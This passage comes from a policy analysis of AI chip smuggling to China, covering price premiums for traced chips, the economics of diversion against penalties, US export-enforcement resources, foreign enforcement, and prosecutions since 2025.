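A premium can draw chips towards the lawful market only if traced and untraced chips compete for the same customers. They do to some extent in the second-hand trade outside China, where a cloud company may choose between a documented server and a cheaper one with gaps in its papers. But buyers in Shenzhen can't lawfully buy a B300 however good its record is, so a better record won't lead them to switch to a traced one.

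In November, B300 rents rose in China and fell elsewhere, as they would in two separate markets. Supply still connects the two, because operators who lost Chinese tenants offered the same capacity to other customers. Smuggling also connects them, since the owner of a server in Malaysia can sell it in either market.

In the lawful market, compliance increasingly determines who can buy chips. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Nvidia's sellers have told neoclouds they can't have GPUs if they rent any computing power to Chinese clients. An operator with a Chinese tenant can't get around this by offering to pay more. An operator with no Chinese tenants can join the queue for GPUs, but it doesn't receive a higher price for its own chips.

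Before the November rule, an operator could sometimes earn a scarcity markup without smuggling anything. In a proposal that Downing describes, the Chinese AI company Moonshot would have paid 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer to rent chips abroad. The rule closed much of that route, removing one reason to keep chips in a data centre outside China.

### Why a premium would shrink

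Tracing is cheap compared with the price of a chip. IAPS's upper estimate for the network of landmark servers used in location checks is $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 per chip if it covered a million chips. Record-keeping and audits would cost more, perhaps $1,000 a server in all. The first seller to offer a verified history for an extra $30,000 would therefore make a large profit.

If one seller charged more for traceable chips, others would soon offer them too. One might charge an extra $20,000 and the next $10,000, until the premium came close to the $1,000 that tracing costs. Nvidia's dominance might slow this for new chips, but the company gives Fleet Intelligence away and has made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. It seems to regard tracing as a condition of doing business rather than a feature to charge extra for.

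A legal requirement would end the premium faster. Once every lawful chip has a record, no lawful buyer pays extra for the record, just as American pharmacies don't pay extra for traceable medicine. The Chip Security Act would bring exported AI chips close to that point. Chips without a record would still sell at a discount.

Older chips could be an exception. Nobody can now create a genuine custody record for an H100 that passed through three resellers in 2023, so competition can't increase the supply of fully documented H100s. If lenders or regulators began to require full histories, the documented chips could keep a premium for the rest of their working lives.

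The discount could push honest owners toward smugglers. If a cloud company has lost the invoices for a $600,000 server, lawful buyers might offer only $450,000, which makes a smuggler's offer $150,000 more attractive than it was when buyers ignored records. A registry could limit this effect by giving existing owners a period to register their chips and have an inspector check them, even if the chips' earlier history is incomplete.

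### The gain from diverting one server

Whether a premium could keep chips out of the grey market is a matter of arithmetic. An owner who diverts a server gives up what a lawful buyer would have paid and has to cover the cost of getting it to China:

gain = price in China − lawful price − cost of diversion

If a server sells for $3.0 million in China and $0.6 million on the lawful market, and diverting it costs $0.3 million for freight, middlemen, false papers and perhaps a dummy to leave in the rack, the gain is $2.1 million. For a premium alone to cancel that gain, lawful buyers would have to pay $2.7 million for a traced server, 350% more than the lawful price. No lawful buyer would do that when an ordinary server costs $0.6 million.

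A penalty could also cancel the gain. If the smuggler has a 25% chance of being caught after the sale and keeps the proceeds, the penalty would have to be:

$2.1 million ÷ 0.25 = $8.4 million per server

The 25% is Epoch AI's central assumption for the share of diversion that has come to light. The chance of paying a penalty is probably lower, because investigators may learn of a scheme but be unable to reach the people behind it. If that chance were 10%, the penalty would have to be $21 million. If the authorities seized the server before the sale in a quarter of cases, the smuggler would lose the $3.0 million too, and a penalty of $5.4 million would be enough.

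The maximum administrative fine is twice the value of the transaction. The fine would be $1.2 million at the lawful price or $6 million at the Chinese price, both below $8.4 million. This calculation leaves out prison, which is a further deterrent, at least for people whom American courts can reach.

The result depends heavily on the prices. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars, and the diversion costs are assumptions. Chinese prices in yuan are converted at about 7.1 to the dollar or taken from the original reports.

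| Case | Price in China | Lawful price | Cost of diversion | Gain | Premium needed | Penalty needed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300, late November 2026 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.10 | 350% | 8.40 |
| Same, lowest US listing | 3.00 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.93 | 251% | 7.72 |
| Same, highest US listing | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 125% | 6.00 |
| B300, April 2026 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 27% | 0.60 |
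| B300, late 2025 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.24 | None | None |
| Same, cheaper diversion | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.04 |
| B200, July 2025 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% | 0.40 |

At the higher US listings the gain is smaller, but the premium would still have to more than double the lawful price. At late-2025 prices, though, smuggling a B300 would have lost money if diversion cost $0.3 million. Smugglers were moving large numbers of chips that year, so their costs must often have been much lower. The July figures are consistent with this, since sellers of B200 servers could make more than $100,000 on each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

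Other reports from 2025 suggest a bigger gap. In March, Chinese resellers wanted at least $600,000 for an eight-chip Blackwell server, while the chips cost $240,000 to $320,000 through official channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms get Blackwell chips by ordering through nearby countries*. That comparison exaggerates the markup because the resellers' price covers the whole server, not just the chips.

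A premium of about 5% could therefore have changed a few owners' minds in late 2025, when the gain from diverting a B300 may have been close to zero. At November 2026 prices, it would make almost no difference, reducing a gain of $2.1 million by $30,000. Middlemen may take a large share of that gain, but even if the owner kept only half, the premium would have to be 175% to match the owner's share.

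A crackdown that blocks other routes and removes some smugglers raises the price in China, which increases the reward for those who remain. Their costs should rise as well, but would have to grow by $2.1 million a server to remove the gain. The November rule may also have widened the price gap by lowering prices in the lawful market. If extra supply lowers the price of a B300 server outside China by 10%, the gain from diverting it rises by $60,000.

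Tracing can do much more by raising the chance of being caught. If regular checks raised it from 25% to 90%, the penalty needed would fall from $8.4 million to about $2.3 million. A regulator could demand a deposit to make sure it collects the penalty, but a $2.3 million deposit on a $600,000 server would cost honest buyers about $187,000 a year at 8% interest.

### Whether lawful sales to China would shrink smuggling

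If no realistic premium can match the scarcity markup, another option is to reduce the markup by selling chips to China lawfully. A company that can buy a chip with a warranty and Nvidia's support has less reason to buy a smuggled one. US policy on the H20 and the H200 has partly tested this idea.

The H20 gives some support to the idea that traceable chips can command a higher price. Tom's Hardware reports that the grey market quietened after Nvidia announced in July 2025 that the US government would soon grant licences for the chip, although some buyers still wanted the more powerful B200. Epoch AI also notes that the announcement seemed to reduce demand for smuggled chips.

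The effect may not have lasted. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports and, as TechSpot notes, urged companies to avoid the chip. Epoch considers it unclear whether the grey market recovered when the expected deliveries failed to arrive. The episode therefore shows how traders reacted to the prospect of legal supply, but it shows very little about the effect of the supply itself.

The H200 should have been a better test, because it is a much stronger chip and the approvals were large. Early in 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, two of them with links to the army, according to The Insider. AMD's chips brought the total to about 880,000. Together, these chips have more computing power than all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate.

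Few of these chips seem to have arrived. According to The Standard, Nvidia had not shipped any H200s by the end of April because the two governments disagreed about the conditions of sale. Kasanmascheff reports in *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers* that Nvidia later made limited shipments and had stopped by 20 November. The number delivered and the prices licensed buyers paid are not publicly known.

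Over the same year, the Chinese price of a B300 server rose more than fivefold. This is compatible with the case for lawful sales, because approvals without deliveries add nothing to supply. It may even support the case slightly. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, sources named uncertainty over H200 exports as one cause of the B300's rise, which suggests that some companies would have accepted an H200 instead if they could have bought one.

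A licensed H200 might well have been cheaper than a smuggled one. The estimate of $320,000 for an H100 system works out at $40,000 a chip. If a licensed H200 cost the same and the US government's 25% came on top, the buyer would pay $50,000. A blacklisted Chinese university paid $61,500 for each of its H200s in October, but it could not have expected a licence. Lawful sales can replace smuggling only for buyers the United States is willing to supply, which excludes Chinese military laboratories and customers in other embargoed countries. One trader in Shenzhen told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips there for four or five years, The Insider reports.

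Lawful sales of weaker products clearly haven't satisfied demand. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. Downing reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards during the year, yet prices for smuggled servers kept rising, though they might have risen further without those purchases. Downing puts the supply of Chinese-designed AI chips at up to 3.5 million in 2026 and demand at well over 5 million, so 880,000 chips of the H200's class would have covered a substantial part of the shortage.

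For that reason, lawful sales could reduce smuggling and still defeat the purpose of the controls. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in chips at a rate of 480,000 H100-equivalents a year in 2025. If the United States delivered 880,000 H200-class chips and smuggling stopped completely, China would still gain far more computing power than it lost. The trade-off looks better to someone who mainly wants to know who has the chips, or who wants Chinese companies to depend on American suppliers, than to someone who wants to limit China's total computing power.

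Lawful sales also need the consent of both governments, and neither has given it reliably. Chinese customs froze imports that Washington had already approved. According to Eastland, congressional leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, and the act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Buyers in China would then still be able to get a B300 only on the grey market.

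## Why the rules are hard to enforce

No realistic premium for traceable chips can match what smugglers earn, so the rules depend on officials catching violators. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that smuggling "is going on" and that stopping diversion was the priority, according to Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026). Peters's unit has a small staff and needs other governments' help for most of its work abroad.

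### Staff and money

*FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony by the head of BIS, puts the enforcement unit's fiscal 2026 funding at $122 million and its staff at 299 positions. CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* gives the same funding figure for 2025. That money has to cover every kind of controlled export, including the cheap components that turn up in Russian missiles. It would buy about 40 B300 servers at the late-November asking price in Shenzhen. Kessler said the unit's officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

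Kessler counted 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. At the February hearing, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that only 11 export control officers were carrying out checks abroad. Some posts may have been vacant, or the two may have counted different jobs. Both numbers are small given that Malaysia alone has 55 approved data-centre projects in operation.

Congress increased BIS's total budget from about $191 million in fiscal 2025, according to Peters, to $235 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). The enforcement unit would get $301 million of that, enough for 669 positions, 65 of them overseas.

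Congress has not approved the increase. A House bill includes the full $450 million (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*), and the House Appropriations Committee passed it by 32 votes to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). But none of the year's 12 spending bills had become law by 30 November (International Business Times UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*).

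A stopgap law holds funding for most programmes at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) makes exceptions for the census, a weather satellite programme and the FBI, but its Commerce Department provisions include none for BIS. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) quotes a senator who expects another extension until February or March. BIS may therefore get no extra money until halfway through the fiscal year, and it would then still need to hire and train new agents.

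Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that the new agents would pay for themselves (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026), and told Congress that each brings in 3 to 10 times their cost in fines (Mondaq, *More Guards, No Guides*). *More Guards, No Guides* also reports that BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026. Applied Materials' settlement over chip-factory equipment accounts for $252 million of that. Unlike large companies with assets in the United States, shell companies mostly don't pay fines, so fine revenue is a poor measure of how many chips the agents would stop. The better argument for hiring them is that BIS can't follow up on the leads it already has.

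### Permission to inspect abroad

BIS claims authority over a chip wherever it is, but its officers need the host government's consent to inspect a building abroad. In China, reselling a smuggled chip breaks no local law, so the police there have no reason to help. When lawmakers asked in February whether the Chinese government delayed American checks, Peters reported seeing no evidence of long delays but agreed that waiting a year would be unreasonable. Avellar and Grunewald think that even in friendlier countries, it may be impractical to track chips owned by a foreign company without a formal agreement between the two governments, because investigators need the company's records and perhaps access to its site.

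Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, which many of the chips pass through, have each taken a different approach.

| Government | Main legal tool | Action so far | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Criminal prosecution | Charges over 74 smuggled servers; searches and arrests | Reaches only people and goods in Taiwan |
| Singapore | Law against fraud | Charges against three men accused of deceiving server suppliers | Prosecutors must prove a lie |
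| Malaysia | Export permits | Permits required since July 2025; disclosure law planned | Smugglers can misdescribe the goods |

Taiwan has gone furthest. GZERO Media reports that in August 2026 its authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers into China. The servers were worth about $40 million, or $540,000 each, which is close to the US price of a B300 server. At the late-November asking price in Shenzhen, they would have sold for more than $220 million. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan also indicted nine people over B300 exports in September, though this may be the same case. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, a Russian trade report, describes another investigation in which the authorities recovered 50 servers that someone had obtained by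 deception after their sale to an authorised reseller. Because so many servers are shipped from Taiwan, its police can sometimes seize them before they leave.

Singapore doesn't generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In February 2025 its prosecutors instead charged three men with fraud, for allegedly giving server suppliers false information about who would end up with the equipment. The court heard that the case involved about $390 million in transactions. Since the alleged victims are the suppliers, prosecutors don't have to show that anyone broke American law. But the approach works only if the buyer lied to the supplier, so it wouldn't cover a buyer who was honest at the time of purchase and later decided to sell to a smuggler.

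Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export, tranship or transit any high-performance AI chip of US origin. The permit rule gives customs a reason to stop an undeclared server, but a smuggler can declare the server as something else. The planned disclosure law would add a count of imported GPUs.

One American indictment suggests that informing a government about smuggling does not always stop it. Prosecutors allege that a Californian company shipped 27 H100 servers to Kuala Lumpur and that a conspirator then told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). The official's response is not publicly known.

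American pressure, such as the November rule's threat of import restrictions, gives these governments more reason to pass laws than to search the data centres of companies investing billions of dollars locally.

### Sellers who check their own customers

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they use them and to take part in inspections. These checks are often left to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who gain from selling more, GZERO Media reports. A salesperson on a 0.5% commission would lose $500,000 if a check ended a $100 million order. Their employers also benefit from these sales. The alleged front company in the Super Micro case became one of the manufacturer's largest customers in 2024 and brought in $99.7 million in one quarter, according to ServerNews.

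Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that US officials think Nvidia should have noticed that a Bangkok customer didn't have the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its servers needed. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is "an opportunity for America" and that owning servers helps a young company raise money for a site. That answer is fair for a first order but much weaker after the customer has bought billions of dollars' worth of servers and still has nowhere to run them.

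Sellers' checks can work, though. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the case against Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, who allegedly planned to send servers to China through sham buyers in Thailand. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance controls stopped the order. A second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. The controls presumably worked because someone had the authority to turn down a $170 million order. Sellers could strengthen such controls by keeping compliance staff outside the sales department and withholding commissions until an independent check confirms that the servers are installed.

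### Rewards for informants

Smuggling servers involves many people, any of whom could report it. In one scheme, workers at several American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. A warehouse worker who reported this would have risked losing their job and gained nothing.

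In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee backed an amendment urging BIS to pay people who report illegal exports of advanced chips to foreign adversaries (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025). Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill with a similar aim that April. The committee's vote did not oblige BIS to pay anyone, and it is unclear whether the bill has advanced since.

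How much an informant can earn depends on where the reward money comes from. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, reporting Applied Materials could have earned an informant $25 million to $76 million, but reporting a smuggler's shell company might have earned almost nothing. Paying a share of the value of seized chips would work better for smuggling cases. The warehouse scheme led to seizures of more than $50 million in chips, so even a 10% reward would have been over $5 million.

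Rewards would also attract mistaken and malicious tips, which an overworked unit would have to sort through. They would do little to persuade a witness in Shenzhen or Johor who fears retaliation, unless BIS could protect that person's identity.

### Prosecutions since 2025

American prosecutors have brought at least six notable cases over smuggled AI chips. For each case, the table shows the time from the earliest reported conduct to the first arrest or charge. These are allegations except where someone has pleaded guilty.

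| Case | Goods | Alleged start | First arrest or charge | Time between | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months | Two arrests |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | $160m of H100s and H200s | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 months | One man and his company pleaded guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s delivered; H100s and H200s stopped | October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months | Four people charged |
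| English, Kelly and Zheng | Two failed orders for 1,250 servers | May 2023 | March 2026 | 34 months | Three arrests |
| Super Micro | $2.5bn of servers | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months | One guilty plea; co-founder pleaded not guilty |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Over $300m of servers | 2023 | September 2026 | About 3 years | One arrest |

Operation Gatekeeper was the quickest and recovered the most. Alan Hao Hsu bought chips from a supplier in North Carolina and exported them under false descriptions, such as "adapter modules", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). His company had almost no assets and ran on more than $50 million in transfers linked to China. Investigators arrested Hsu in May 2025 and stopped about $100 million of chips from leaving the country. He pleaded guilty that October to charges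 carrying up to 10 years in prison and agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Sentencing was set for February 2026. Two other men face related charges.

The Wire China points out that the government announced the operation on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Hsu's shipments had included H200s. Licensed sales are legally different from smuggling, but it is harder for the government to present a chip as a grave danger to the country on the day the president agrees to allow its sale.

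Prosecutors in Florida charged four people over Janford Realtor, a supposed property company in Tampa (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to Fortune (2025), members of the group allegedly found customers in China before ordering Nvidia chips through Janford and another American firm. Law enforcement stopped two shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

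The ALX case shows how long a small firm can keep operating. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang's company opened shortly after the 2022 controls and allegedly exported chips until July 2025, according to Freifeld. The charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In June 2026, a judge in the same federal district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, 2026). The defendant may have been Geng or Yang, but this is unconfirmed. Federal prisoners serving more than a year can earn time off for good conduct, so a person with this sentence could spend about ten months in custody.

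The latest case is the largest after the Super Micro case. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of giving manufacturers false papers that named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then sending the servers to China. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024 alone. Nvidia said the arrest showed that smuggling was "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

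The delays make that hard to accept. In four of the six cases, more than two years passed between the alleged start and the first arrest or charge. By then, a chip that reached China in 2023 would have done much of its useful work, and an arrest doesn't recover it. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates quoted by Gerut, expects that cases now under investigation won't lead to charges for several years. The prosecutions of 2026 therefore mostly concern a period when the markup was far smaller, so they provide little evidence of whether smugglers are deterred at present prices.

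Peters told Congress that fines should start at four times the value of the transaction, up from the current maximum of twice the value. The minimum fine on a $600,000 server would then be $2.4 million, well short of the $8.4 million needed to offset the gain from smuggling it if the chance of being caught is 25%.

BIS's total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. Penalties probably deter smugglers less than lawful sellers, who have assets and reputations to lose. Deterring lawful sellers can still reduce smuggling indirectly, because every smuggler needs someone to sell them a server.

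### When arrests raise the price

Seizures and arrests leave fewer chips on the grey market, so prices rise and the next smuggler earns more. Greg Thomas, whose company ChainSentry monitors grey markets in chips, told Gerut that export controls had created an artificial scarcity and that the money was "just too good".

The effect is easiest to see in the share of shipments that a smuggler can afford to lose. If a seized server costs the smuggler only the server and the expense of moving it, then:

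break-even share seized = 1 − (cost of buying and moving a server ÷ price in China)

In April 2026 a server sold for about $1 million in China. If buying it cost $0.55 million and moving it $0.3 million, smugglers would have lost money once the authorities seized more than 15% of shipments. At the late-November price of $3 million and a total cost of $0.9 million, that threshold rises to 70%, so enforcement that would have made smuggling unprofitable in April could have left it profitable in November. If the crackdown also raised the cost of moving a server to $1 million, the threshold would fall to 47%.

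Enforcement may still be working when the price of smuggled chips rises. Suppose smugglers sell 10,000 servers a year at $1 million each, and a crackdown raises costs on every route enough to double the price. Sales would then depend on how strongly buyers react to the higher price, which economists call the elasticity of demand.

| Buyers' reaction to the doubled price | Servers sold | Smugglers' revenue |
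|---|---|---|
| None (elasticity 0) | 10,000 | $20bn |
| Weak (elasticity 0.5) | 7,100 | $14.1bn |
| Strong (elasticity 1.5) | 3,500 | $7.1bn |

If buyers react only weakly to higher prices, smuggling revenue grows by 41% while 29% fewer servers reach China. For a government that wants to limit China's computing power, the drop in servers matters more. The economists Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman made a similar point about illegal drugs in 2006, and counted the growing revenue as one of the costs of prohibition because criminals spend much of it on avoiding capture.

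These reductions last only if smugglers' extra costs do. A single large seizure raises the price of chips sharply but doesn't make other routes more expensive to use, so newcomers enter and supply recovers once they are organised. Enforcement keeps the quantity down when it raises the risk on most routes for a long time and makes it hard for newcomers to get chips.

The second condition is easier to meet for chips than for drugs. A farmer can plant more poppies when the price of heroin rises, but nobody outside a few factories can make a B300. A newcomer to the trade has to buy one from somebody, so strict sellers can limit smuggling even when the price is very high. Servers already installed abroad are the weak point, particularly those held by operators in Southeast Asia that have lost their Chinese tenants. Stopping new shipments doesn't remove these servers, and the higher price gives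 their owners more reason to sell.

The evidence so far fits both parts of this account. Prices fell in mid-2025 as smuggling grew, so the early arrests can't have restricted supply much. The steep price rise in 2026 suggests a real shortage, though growing demand and Chinese customs restrictions also contributed. Without an estimate of how many chips arrived in 2026, nobody can tell whether supply fell or only failed to keep up with demand.

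### Where buyers turn instead

Some buyers who can't get a smuggled server will find computing power elsewhere, which reduces what enforcement achieves. Many rented chips abroad until the November rule restricted this. For the United States, renting was still a lesser problem than smuggling, because an operator can cut off a customer in minutes, but a server smuggled into Shenzhen stays there.

A CyberScoop article by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that export controls don't stop Chinese companies from buying chips inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had done so and then leased or sold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The rules cover shipping the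 chips abroad but not the first purchase, so BIS may not learn of the buyer until the chips are on their way.

Smugglers can also switch transit countries. Lui allegedly used Malaysia and Singapore when exports to either country didn't need a licence. Now that exports to both do, smugglers have a reason to name customers elsewhere. Rybicki expects BIS to post agents to Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and other transit countries.

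Buyers who switch to older chips need about eleven A100s to match the TPP of one B300, and together those A100s use roughly three times as much electricity. The threefold rise in A100 server prices suggests that many buyers switched anyway. Switching gives them less computing power for their money, which is what the controls are meant to do.

Among possible substitutes, Chinese-made chips worry critics of the controls most. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Huawei's progress meant Chinese buyers didn't need to smuggle Nvidia hardware, according to Engadget. That claim is hard to reconcile with asking prices of $3 million a server.

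### Buying time or building up a rival

Enforcement can be imperfect and still achieve what supporters of strict enforcement want. If smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, stopping even half of the flow would noticeably slow Chinese developers. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful as long as it makes evasion more expensive. On this view, enforcement gives the United States and its allies more time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

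Critics reply that scarcity is the best help a Chinese chipmaker could get, because it guarantees customers and each company that adapts its code to Huawei's chips is no longer tied to CUDA. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government also says the controls have strengthened its industry. The government has an obvious interest in discouraging the controls, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

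How quickly a crackdown on smuggling would help Chinese chipmakers depends largely on whether they are short of customers or of production capacity. By the estimates Downing reports, demand for AI chips in China is already well above what they can supply, so a buyer who loses access to smuggled chips mostly has to wait. Output depends on factories, equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which other US controls restrict. The critics have a stronger case over five or ten years, because high prices bring Chinese firms profits to invest in new factories, and their customers' software will gradually improve.

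It is also unclear how much of China's drive for self-sufficiency is a response to enforcement. The government has blocked chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it would probably pursue self-sufficiency whether or not BIS caught more smugglers. The original controls gave it a strong reason to do so, and that reason remains even if enforcement is loose. Controls that are widely evaded may therefore be the worst option for the United States, since China's chipmakers get the political support that comes with an embargo while its AI companies still get Nvidia's chips.

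In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress acknowledged that controls one country imposes on widely available goods are generally less effective. The B300 is not widely available today. If Chinese factories could make comparable chips in large numbers, few buyers would pay $3 million for a smuggled server, and stopping smugglers would no longer gain the United States much time.
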